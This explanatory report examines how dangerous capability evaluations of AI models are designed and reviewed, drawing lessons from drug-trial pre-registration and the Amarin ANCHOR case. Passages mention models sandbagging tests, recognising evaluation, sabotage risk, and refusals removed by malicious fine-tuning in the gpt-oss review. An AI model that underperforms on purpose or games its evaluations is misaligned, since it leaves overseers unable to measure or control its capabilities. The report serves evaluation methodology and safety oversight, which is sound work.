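# Reviewing the design of dangerous capability evaluations

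## What a dangerous capability evaluation is and why its design needs review

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would materially help cause severe harm. Developers usually run these tests themselves before releasing a model. The tests mainly cover help with chemical and biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to automate AI research. Several developers have published safety frameworks that define thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The evaluation provides evidence about whether a new model has reached a threshold.

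A model that passes a dangerous capability evaluation is plainly worrying, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the score looks the same whether the model lacks the capability or the test is too weak to reveal it. Methodology review is an outside examination of how someone designed, ran and interpreted an evaluation, without necessarily repeating it. Its purpose is to find out how strongly a failure indicates that the model lacks the capability.

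### From threat scenario to release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation begins with threat modelling, in which evaluators and specialists identify the harms worth worrying about and write scenarios of how each might happen. Those scenarios then shape the tests, and the results inform decisions about safeguards and further development, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

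Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Mythos 5.1 and described them in September 2026 in the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a release. In one scenario, a well-resourced team wants to develop a new chemical or biological weapon but lacks the necessary expertise, which only a few specialists have. A model crosses the threshold for this scenario, CB-2, if it can replace one of those specialists at every stage from designing the agent to dispersing it.

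Nobody can responsibly test that by having a model build a weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on one such task. The model gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It has to predict the scores of other sequences, and then design new ones that would score as high as possible. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, with a budget of two hours of tool use and a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology, who had done the same task. The lower benchmark was their 75th percentile, and the higher was their best score.

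Mythos 5.1 beat the lower mark on both prediction and design, and one of its runs predicted better than any of the humans. Anthropic regards the task as "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences. The high scores therefore don't show that the model is dangerous, but they do rule out the decent evidence of safety that low scores would have provided.

The decision therefore depended on specialists' judgment. Specialists in biology and chemical defence worked through weapon scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The specialists complained of unoriginal ideas, over-optimistic plans and mistakes that took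 expertise to catch. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2 and released it with the same expanded restrictions on sensitive biology as the previous Mythos model.

The conclusion is reasonable on that evidence, but it depends on details that a headline would leave out. The specialists generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, trained to answer all requests so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Anthropic found similar disqualifying weaknesses in the released model, but suspects they were stronger in the helpful-only version. It says only that its confidence in the conclusion is modestly lower. An outside reviewer could examine how much lower it should be.

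Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it.

### The formats

Evaluations come in several formats. In a question set, the model answers written questions and the evaluator compares its score with that of human experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. In an agent task, such as the RNA exercise, the model works through many steps inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, retries and instructions. An uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who do not, for example two groups of novices attempting a simulated version of the steps in an attack. In expert judgement, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and rate the results. In a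 staff survey, the developer asks its employees how useful they find the model, as Anthropic did as part of its autonomy tests for Claude Opus 4.5.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can run automated question sets quickly but often learn little from them about what a model could do in practice. It says uplift studies and expert-led testing take longer but come closer to real conditions. Surveys can also mislead, because people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, they reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain on average. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, suspects that these reports were too high.

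What the score measures also matters. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, points out that evaluations typically report only one of three things: what a model knows, how often it refuses, or how harmful its answers are. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them. Or it may refuse nearly every request but give usable instructions when it does answer, so that its high refusal rate makes it look safer than it is. Refusals are also poor evidence that a model *cannot* do something, because an attacker may get round them with a cleverly worded prompt or remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.

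### What a clean result is worth

A rule-out claim is the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability, drawn from its failure on a test. Release decisions depend heavily on such claims. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could no longer rule out that its model Astra had reached the threshold it calls Critical. A model is at that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do this, but losing the rule-out claim led it to tighten security and pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

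The positive finding followed within weeks and needed much less argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI now judged that Astra met the threshold. It had meanwhile delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's system card for the release (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

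A working attack proves that the model can produce one, however badly the evaluators designed the rest of the test, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

How much a failed test does count for depends on its miss rate, the chance that the evaluation reports no dangerous capability when the model has it. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a new model has the capability, and that the test correctly clears 95% of models that lack it. Then, after a clean result,

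chance that the model is capable = (0.20 × miss rate) ÷ (0.20 × miss rate + 0.80 × 0.95)

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are capable and 800 are not. The test clears 760 of the 800 that are not. The miss rate determines how many of the 200 capable models it also clears.

| Miss rate (invented) | Capable models cleared | Incapable models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
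| 10% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 60% | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| 95% | 190 | 760 | 20% |

The developer could publish the same sentence about the result in every row. With a 10% miss rate, a clean result cuts the estimated chance that the model is dangerous to about an eighth of what it was. With a 60% miss rate, it cuts that chance by only about a third. In the bottom row, the test clears capable and incapable models equally often, so the developer learns nothing from running it.

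The results also depend on the assumed chance, before testing, that the model has the capability. That chance rises as models improve. If it is 50%, the first two rows become about 10% and 39%. A test that was good enough for one generation of models can therefore be too weak for the next, even if the test itself hasn't changed.

Hardly anyone knows the miss rate of a dangerous capability evaluation. Doctors can estimate a blood test's miss rate by giving the test to patients who certainly have the disease. Evaluators rarely have models that certainly have the dangerous capability, so they mostly have to rely on arguments about the evaluation's design.

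In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically how tests can miss dangerous capabilities. They place danger on a single scale, give the set of tests a sensitivity at each point on it, and estimate what the AI system can do from the most dangerous thing the tests detect. The chance of missing a threshold crossing is then exp(−*S*), where *S* is the sensitivity added up between the threshold and the system's true level. By this formula, reducing the miss rate from 60% to 10% takes about four and a half times as much sensitivity over the same stretch. Tests are also most likely to miss a system that has only just crossed the threshold, because the sensitivity adds up over a shorter stretch. Real capabilities do not line up on one scale, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that actual sensitivities will usually be hard to measure,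 so their model is more useful for showing what the miss rate depends on than for calculating it.

Evaluations sometimes miss a model's capabilities, and the gap can be large. A common cause is weak elicitation, which means too little effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. In a later project, the same model with a better harness exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

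A test can also measure the wrong skill. Evaluators often focus on a "bottleneck", a step that specialists believe holds attackers back. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of thinking up novel biological threats. A model may fail at that and still help with a weapon in some way that nobody tested. Two models that each fail might also succeed together if one can generate ideas and the other can work out the details.

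Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations using current methods cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, however carefully they are done. Taken strictly, this would invalidate every rule-out claim, but they allow an exception in principle where the worry is misuse by people. In that case, evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities, which is a much lower standard than finding everything the model could ever do. A reviewer can check a design against this standard by asking, for instance, whether the evaluators had a helpful-only model or a larger computing budget than the attacker in the scenario. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations at the time met even this standard. The exception does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, or might underperform on purpose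 during the test.

### Three forms of outside assessment

Outsiders can check a developer's conclusion in several ways, only some of which involve examining the developer's test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three. In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation tests the model with its own methods and reaches its own finding. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic problems from their field and report through structured surveys. OpenAI had biology experts do this with a helpful-only model to judge how far it would help a novice. In a methodology review, outsiders assess how the developer tests the model and interprets the results.

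The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts the same activities by purpose. Independent evaluation falls under "robustness", which means testing whether a safety conclusion holds when a different method is used. Expert probing fits best under "supplementation", where outsiders contribute knowledge that the developer lacks. Methodology review belongs to "confirmation", together with replication (running the developer's tests again) and holistic review (checking the whole argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion). Both schemes come from the companies under assessment or their association, but the distinctions are still useful.

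The differences between forms of assessment matter because one may not cover what another would. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR studied whether the model could automate AI research, using information from Anthropic, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate long research projects. It also said that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular Anthropic threshold or to assess how Anthropic calculated its productivity figures, so the methods behind those figures remained unreviewed.

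Sometimes outside review is the only practical choice. OpenAI chose it for its evaluation of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The evaluation used large-scale fine-tuning to bring out the model's most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reasoned that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such an experiment, so outsiders would be more useful checking its claims than attempting similar work.

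The drawback is that the reviewer judges evidence that someone else produced. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors or faults that appear only when a test is running. A reviewer with full records of the model's attempts might well notice some of these, such as a broken tool or an answer cut off halfway, so the warning is perhaps a little too strong. But the developer decides which experiments to run and which records to hand over, and a reviewer who never runs the model has little way to find out what was left out.

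## How drug trials are reviewed before their results are known

Drug regulators also judge evidence that someone else produced. The company behind a new drug, known as the sponsor, usually runs the trials, chooses what to measure and analyses the data. Regulators, statisticians and medical journals have responded by making sponsors commit to a design in writing before anyone can know the result. Outsiders can then compare what the sponsor did with what it promised, and can object to a weak design while there is still time to change it.

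This works partly because most large trials have a clear moment when the results become known. The sponsor randomly assigns patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, often an inactive placebo, and neither patients nor staff know who is getting which. Data can therefore build up for years without showing whether the drug works. After the last measurement, the sponsor reveals which treatment each patient received, a step called unblinding. The aim is to settle every important choice before then.

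### What the sponsor fixes in advance

The common guideline for drug trials is E9, issued by the ICH, an international body that sets shared standards for testing medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the American edition as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). The ICH asks every sponsor to write a protocol before the trial begins, covering the design, the conduct and the main features of the analysis. It also distinguishes confirmatory trials, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory trials, in which researchers may change course as they learn. Exploratory trials can suggest what to test next, but they can't serve as formal proof that a drug works.

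The most important item in the protocol is the primary endpoint, the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds or fails. The ICH generally wants only one, with an exact definition. "Mortality" is too vague, because a statistician could compare the share of patients alive on a fixed date or how long patients survived, and the results may differ. If the endpoint involves a cut-off, such as a diastolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg, the sponsor has to state the cut-off too, since anyone who has seen the data could pick one that makes the drug look better. The ICH considers it almost always unacceptable to redefine the primary endpoint after unblinding.

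When the outcome that matters takes too long to observe, the sponsor may use a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test, that is supposed to predict it, much as AI evaluators use proxy tasks. The ICH warns that some treatments have improved a surrogate and still harmed patients, while others have helped patients without any measurable effect on the surrogate. The best evidence for a surrogate comes from earlier trials in which changing it also changed the outcome. Even then, a surrogate that predicts the outcome for one drug may not predict it for another that works differently.

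Next, the sponsor calculates how many patients it needs. This requires stating the smallest effect it wants to detect and how much risk it will accept of two kinds of error. A type I error is finding an effect that isn't there, and by convention its probability is kept at 5% or less. A type II error is missing an effect that is there, and its probability is usually set at 10% to 20%. Drug companies record this second figure, the trial's miss rate, before the first patient enrols, but AI evaluators hardly ever know the miss rate of their own tests.

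An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that 10% of patients on placebo will have a heart attack during the trial, and that doctors would want to know about a drug that cut this to 8%. For a 5% type I error and a 10% type II error, a standard formula gives

patients per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 4,300

where 1.96 and 1.28 come from the two error rates. A more hopeful sponsor, expecting the drug to cut heart attacks to 5%, would need only about 580 patients per group. But if the true figure were 8%, a trial of that size would miss the benefit nearly four times in five. The ICH therefore asks sponsors to justify their assumptions and to examine how the required number changes if those assumptions are wrong.

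The technical detail goes into a statistical analysis plan, where the sponsor fixes, before seeing results, how it will analyse the data and what will count as success. The sponsor can write the plan after the protocol and may revise it once the data are in, as long as it doesn't know which patients received which treatment. It might do so if a statistician notices, for example, that an unexpected number of patients skipped their last visit. The sponsor then finalises the plan and records the date, along with the date the trial is unblinded. Guidelines published by Gamble and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017 list what a plan should contain, including a history of its revisions and the reason for each.

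The ICH concedes that no single way of handling missing values suits every trial, so it asks sponsors to choose a method in advance and check whether the result depends on it. It also wants missing values to be distinguishable from zeros in the records.

This turned out not to be enough, because people disagreed about what was missing. Bretz (2025) gives the example of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, where FDA and the sponsor argued imprecisely about "missing data", some of which was not missing. Suppose a patient's blood sugar stays too high, a doctor adds a second drug, and the clinic then takes its scheduled measurement. That measurement isn't missing. It belongs in the analysis if the trial is meant to estimate how patients fare after a doctor prescribes the new drug, whatever else they end up taking, but not if it is meant to estimate what the new drug would have done alone.

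The ICH responded in November 2019 with an addendum, which FDA published in the US as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The addendum introduced the estimand, the exact quantity that a trial estimates. *Industry Seeks Clarity on ICH Guideline on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis* (Brennan, 2018) quotes the ICH's wording, "the target of estimation to address the scientific question of interest". A sponsor now has to say how it will treat events that complicate the answer, such as a patient stopping the drug, taking rescue medication or dying before the measurement. It chooses an analysis to fit the estimand and has to amend the protocol if the estimand changes. Practitioners still find this difficult, and in December 2025 *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) was still compiling topics that needed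 clarification.

### Who checks the plan and watches the trial

A qualified statistician on the sponsor's side first approves the protocol and any amendments. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, decides whether the trial may enrol patients. The FDA's doctors and statisticians can comment on the design before the trial and examine the data afterwards.

Somebody may also need to look at results during the trial, because continuing would be wrong if the drug was clearly working or clearly doing harm. But each look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. Five evenly spaced looks, each with a 5% error rate, give a false positive about 14% of the time. Sponsors therefore plan these interim analyses and write down the stopping rules in advance. They generally require more evidence to stop for benefit than for harm.

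The ICH doesn't want the people running the trial to see the interim results, since they might then recruit different patients or treat patients differently. For many trials, especially those of major public health significance, it recommends an independent data monitoring committee of outside scientists, including statisticians. The committee sees how the groups compare and advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The investigators learn only the decision. The committee also keeps records of its meetings and of the interim results so others can review them after the trial.

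### Special Protocol Assessment

Since 1997, American law has also let sponsors ask FDA for a written agreement on the design and size of a trial. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), these agreements are mainly for trials that will provide the primary evidence that a drug works. Certain animal studies, tests of how long a drug keeps, and studies comparing a biological drug with an established one also qualify, but a clinical trial that has already begun does not.

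The sponsor normally meets FDA first. It then submits a complete protocol with the planned analysis, the reasons for its main choices and a list of specific questions. FDA aims to reply within 45 calendar days, though it can take longer if it wants advice from outside experts. If the sponsor sends an unrequested revision in the meantime, FDA treats the revision as a new submission and restarts the 45 days. Reviewers concentrate on the features that could decide whether the trial is adequate, such as who can enter it, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analysis, and do not go through the protocol line by line. A sponsor that fails to get agreement can run the trial anyway and argue its case when it applies for approval.

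An agreement binds FDA to its view of those critical features, but it doesn't guarantee that FDA will approve the drug. Once the trial has begun, the terms can change only if both sides consent in writing, or if an FDA director finds that a "substantial scientific issue" about safety or effectiveness has emerged since testing started. That could be new evidence that the agreed endpoint is a poor measure of patients' health, a safety concern about similar drugs, or a discovery that the sponsor left out relevant facts. FDA is also no longer bound if the sponsor substantively changes the protocol without FDA's consent.

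The FDA rarely withdraws from an agreement. It reports issuing more than 1,000 between 1997 and 2016 and rescinding fewer than 1% of them. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), a sworn statement by an FDA office director, gives ten rescissions out of about 1,000 agreements, but over only seven years. Both accounts put the rate at about 1% or lower.

### The ANCHOR trial

One of the rescinded agreements concerned Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug from the company Amarin. It lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin wanted to sell it to people who still had high triglycerides while taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs. In July 2009 it agreed with FDA on a trial called ANCHOR. The primary endpoint was the percentage change in triglycerides over 12 weeks, as a surrogate for avoiding heart attacks and strokes, which was what patients cared about.

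FDA also required Amarin to begin a second trial, REDUCE-IT, which would count cardiovascular events directly rather than rely on the surrogate. It would not accept an application until Amarin had enrolled at least half the patients for that trial. Amarin said it spent more than $100 million and over 16 months meeting this condition, according to *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States FDA* (Engelmayer, 2015), a federal judge's opinion in a later dispute over how Amarin could promote the drug.

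ANCHOR met every numerical target in the agreement. The difference in triglycerides between Vascepa and placebo was 21.5%. Rosebraugh recounts that three trials of other drugs were meanwhile weakening the case for triglycerides as a surrogate for cardiovascular events. ACCORD-Lipid, published in March 2010, added fenofibrate to a statin. AIM-HIGH added niacin, and its organisers stopped it early because a planned interim analysis showed no benefit. HPS2-THRIVE tested niacin again in 25,673 patients and reported in March 2013. All three trials used drugs that lowered triglycerides, but none showed a significant reduction in cardiovascular events.

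Amarin had applied for approval in February 2013. In October an advisory committee voted 9 to 2 against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT was complete. FDA rescinded the agreement on 29 October, rejected Amarin's appeals and refused the application in April 2015.

Amarin objected that fenofibrate and niacin work differently from Vascepa. The ICH's warning about surrogates partly supports this objection, since the failure of two other drugs doesn't prove that Vascepa would fail. But the warning also left little reason to infer from lower triglycerides that Vascepa would succeed. FDA's timing is easier to criticise. The first of the three trials appeared only eight months after the agreement, yet FDA did not rescind the agreement until Amarin had finished ANCHOR and applied for approval. The agreement's limits were also easy to misunderstand. Engelmayer wrote that FDA "must approve" a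 drug that meets the agreed benchmarks, but FDA describes its obligation differently.

In REDUCE-IT, whose results came out in 2018, patients on Vascepa had about a quarter fewer major cardiovascular events than patients on placebo, and in 2019 FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk. The benefit was much the same whatever triglyceride level patients reached, so the trial did not show that triglycerides were a good surrogate for cardiovascular risk. Some critics suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo capsules harmed the comparison group and made Vascepa look better than it was. Amarin had followed the agreed design for ANCHOR, but a trial that measured only blood fats could not show whether the drug prevented heart attacks.

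### Evidence that early commitment changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had registered their outcomes in advance on the public database ClinicalTrials.gov, and none of the earlier ones had.

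In 12 of the 25 later trials, some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main result, though the benefit could easily have been luck. A trial with ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 40% chance of at least one.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. Industry funding did not explain the decline either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Kaplan and Irvin did not test whether the earlier trials had easier endpoints, but their tables provide some evidence. More than half of the earlier trials used measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, whereas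 the later ones mostly counted illness or death. Among the trials that counted illness or death, the share with a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot conclude that registration caused the decline. All of the later trials had registered and none of the earlier ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running trials.

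A second comparison is the registered report, used in psychology. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish whatever they find if they follow the plan. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) checked whether the data supported the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. It was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

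A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but researchers chose which format to use, and they may choose registered reports for riskier ideas or to repeat earlier studies that they doubt. The format also both stops journals from rejecting a paper because its result is dull and makes it harder for researchers to adjust the analysis until they find an effect. Scheel and colleagues think either or both of these changes could plausibly explain part of the gap, but their comparison can't separate them. The distinction matters for AI evaluations because a developer that commits to an analysis might still publish only the results it likes.

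### How far the comparison with AI evaluations holds

Both studies concern researchers who usually hoped for a positive result. A developer testing for a dangerous capability usually hopes for a negative result, because that makes it easier to release the model. If loose plans also bias AI evaluations toward the result the developer hopes for, too many evaluations will find no dangerous capability.

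A rule-out claim is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Its closest parallel in drug testing is a noninferiority trial, in which a sponsor tries to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one. Careless work tends to blur the difference between the groups in a trial, which hurts a sponsor trying to show a difference but helps one trying to show noninferiority. FDA's edition of E9, a guideline on trial statistics, warns that many flaws in noninferiority trials push the result towards a finding of equivalence. Rule-out claims have the same weakness, since a broken tool or a clumsy prompt makes a model look safer.

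The ICH's remedies for noninferiority trials carry over well to capability evaluations. Sponsors have to state in advance how much worse than the existing drug the new one could acceptably be. They can claim success only if the confidence interval excludes any larger difference, so finding no significant difference isn't enough. Where possible, they can also include a placebo group. If the trial shows no difference between the existing drug and the placebo, it could hardly have detected that the new drug was worse. A developer could likewise state in advance the highest success rate it would accept as evidence of safety. It could also include a task that the model can certainly do, or have a skilled person attempt the test with the same tools. If the model fails that task or the person fails the test, the test is probably at fault.

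Estimands are just as useful. "The model" could mean the released version with its safeguards, a helpful-only version, or whatever an attacker could produce by fine-tuning. An attempt can also go wrong because the model refuses, a tool crashes, or the token budget runs out halfway through. An evaluator who scores all of these as failures is recording missing values as zeros. That may be right when the test is meant to measure how the released product behaves, but it is wrong when the test is meant to measure what the model can do. Writing a plan beforehand forces the evaluator to decide which the test is for.

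Time is a more serious obstacle. Amarin filed its application more than three and a half years after the ANCHOR agreement, so a 45-day review added little to the total time. An AI evaluation may take a few weeks, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about two months apart. A full review before every test would delay each release or, more likely, not happen. Reviewers could instead examine a standing protocol once and then, for each new model, check only what the developer has changed and whether the old test is still strong enough.

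A drug also keeps the same formula throughout a confirmatory trial, whereas an AI developer may test one version of a model and release another, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. FDA faces a milder form of this problem when a drug trial relies on a diagnostic device. If someone changes the device partway through and the results become harder to interpret, FDA may treat that as grounds for rescinding an agreement. An AI developer could specify in advance which changes to a model or its harness would require a new test.

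AI evaluations also lack a moment of unblinding. Staff see scores as soon as a run finishes, so they can adjust the prompts, try again and decide afterwards which run counts. To limit this, evaluators can separate exploratory from confirmatory work by experimenting freely on practice tasks, then freezing the procedure and running the final test. If someone finds a better prompt after the final test and the model succeeds, the developer shouldn't ignore that result because it wasn't in the plan. But later work shouldn't be used to dismiss a final test that found a dangerous capability. Trial sponsors follow similar reasoning when they accept less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

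The test subject poses a harder problem in AI evaluations because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and might underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Blinding helps keep patients' expectations from affecting a trial, but hiding treatment codes doesn't address either problem. Publishing a detailed evaluation plan could make them worse if the text ended up in a later model's training data. Trial designers already leave the block length, which determines how often random assignment balances the groups, out of the protocol so that staff can't guess which treatment comes next. An AI developer could similarly publish its decision rule but share the test questions only with an outside reviewer.

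The regulator's power to withhold approval is the part of drug review that transfers least to AI. A sponsor has a strong reason to seek FDA's agreement because it can't market the drug without FDA's approval, whereas few regulators can block the release of a model, and laws requiring AI audits are new. Medical journals put pressure on researchers without the power to block a drug. Soon after 2001, many leading journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, as Kaplan and Irvin note, and researchers needed those journals. AI developers don't, because they can publish their results themselves. They can still give a dated plan to someone outside the company before testing starts, so that any later change is visible. The public can't check for such changes when a developer pre-registers thresholds but never discloses them, as OpenAI has done.

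## Setting up a review: timing, scope and documents

The value of an outside review depends on when it takes place, which questions it covers and which documents the developer hands over. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for verifying developers' safety claims from outside, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. A reviewer should therefore settle the terms before starting work.

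### The order of work

The reviewer and the developer first agree on the claim under review. It needs to name the version of the model, the attacker and the threshold, because "the model is safe" is too broad to check. For example, the claim might be that an attacker with $5 million of computing could not fine-tune this model to give novices real help with a known pathogen. Once the claim is in writing, both sides can work out what evidence bears on it and what the reviewer may comment on. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for pre-registering and reporting AI evaluations, also covers the project's goals in its first phase.

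Next, the developer freezes the plan and gives the reviewer a dated copy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a starting template. It requires researchers to specify the models, the settings and the complete prompts before they collect data. For a model accessed over the internet, they also record the version and the date of access, because the provider may change the model's behaviour without changing its name. A dangerous capability evaluation needs a few more entries, including the harness, the computing budget and the rule for turning scores into a conclusion.

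The reviewer then reads the documents and questions the evaluators, preferably in that order. Written methods tend to leave out approaches that the evaluators tried and dropped, such as a particular prompt. A reviewer who knows the documents well can ask about these omissions.

After the meeting, the reviewer sends recommendations, ranked by how likely each is to change the conclusion. A developer close to a release date won't do everything, and an unranked list makes it easy to pick the items that take the least work. Finally, the reviewer checks the revised work directly, because a developer may sincerely report that it has adopted a recommendation when the weakness is still there.

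### When to review

A review can change the most before testing begins, because the reviewer can object to the tasks, the comparison with human experts or the threshold before anyone spends money on the wrong experiment. FDA's Special Protocol Assessments take place at this stage. But the reviewer has only the plan to go on, and can't see problems that arise during testing, such as a tool crashing or the model refusing a third of the questions.

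A pilot, which may be a small trial run or a full run on an earlier model, reveals such problems. A reviewer who joins between the pilot and the main run can read what a model did and still ask for new tasks, more training data or better tools. Neither the reviewer nor the evaluation team knows the main result yet, so neither can choose changes based on how they would affect it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an unusually strict version of this, though for a different problem, in which researchers can try one language model or setting after another until they get the result they want. The pilot covered 14 existing models in 11 configurations. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their datasets, settings, rules for excluding answers and a definition of which future models would count. They then tested the six models that qualified,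 none of which existed when they registered the plan. A developer could do much the same by running its pilot on the predecessor of the model it plans to release. A pilot on the weaker model may miss some problems, though, such as a test that is too easy for its successor.

Once the results are in, the reviewer can examine the whole argument, including the developer's conclusions from the scores. The developer can still correct its reasoning, run extra tests or add safeguards. But because it already knows the results, it may be more willing to repeat a worrying test than a reassuring one.

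At this stage, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, first in the version of 11 February and then in a revised version received on 3 March. In May, METR published a similar pair of reviews of Anthropic's case about the catastrophic risk from automated AI research. In the updated review, METR raised no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic could address that objection in writing, without repeating an experiment. But the case covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the review did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

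The best time to review a new kind of test is probably between the pilot and the main run, with a shorter check afterwards. A familiar test may need only the shorter check. Either way, the reviewer needs enough time to use the documents. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat the time allowed as part of an evaluator's access, and report that outside evaluators often get little time.

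### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI brought in reviewers between a pilot and a main run for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw them or add safeguards. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

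Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI trained a model as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it hardly ever refused. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. Their imagined attacker has technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

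OpenAI first tried the fine-tuning method on an existing model, o4-mini. It then invited comments from METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR received an early draft of the paper with the pilot results, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The process took several weeks.

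OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions that would improve elicitation or add an evaluation, and that bore on catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out each suggestion within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about elicitation, six were for additional evaluations, three were requests for information and one was for a safeguard. METR marked six of the 17 as high-urgency.

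Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a set of questions about published laboratory procedures. OpenAI's version has 108 questions. Each gives a procedure with a planted error and describes the failed experiment, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was close to the High threshold, had beaten the human experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore reasoned that the verdict on a new model might depend on ProtocolQA.

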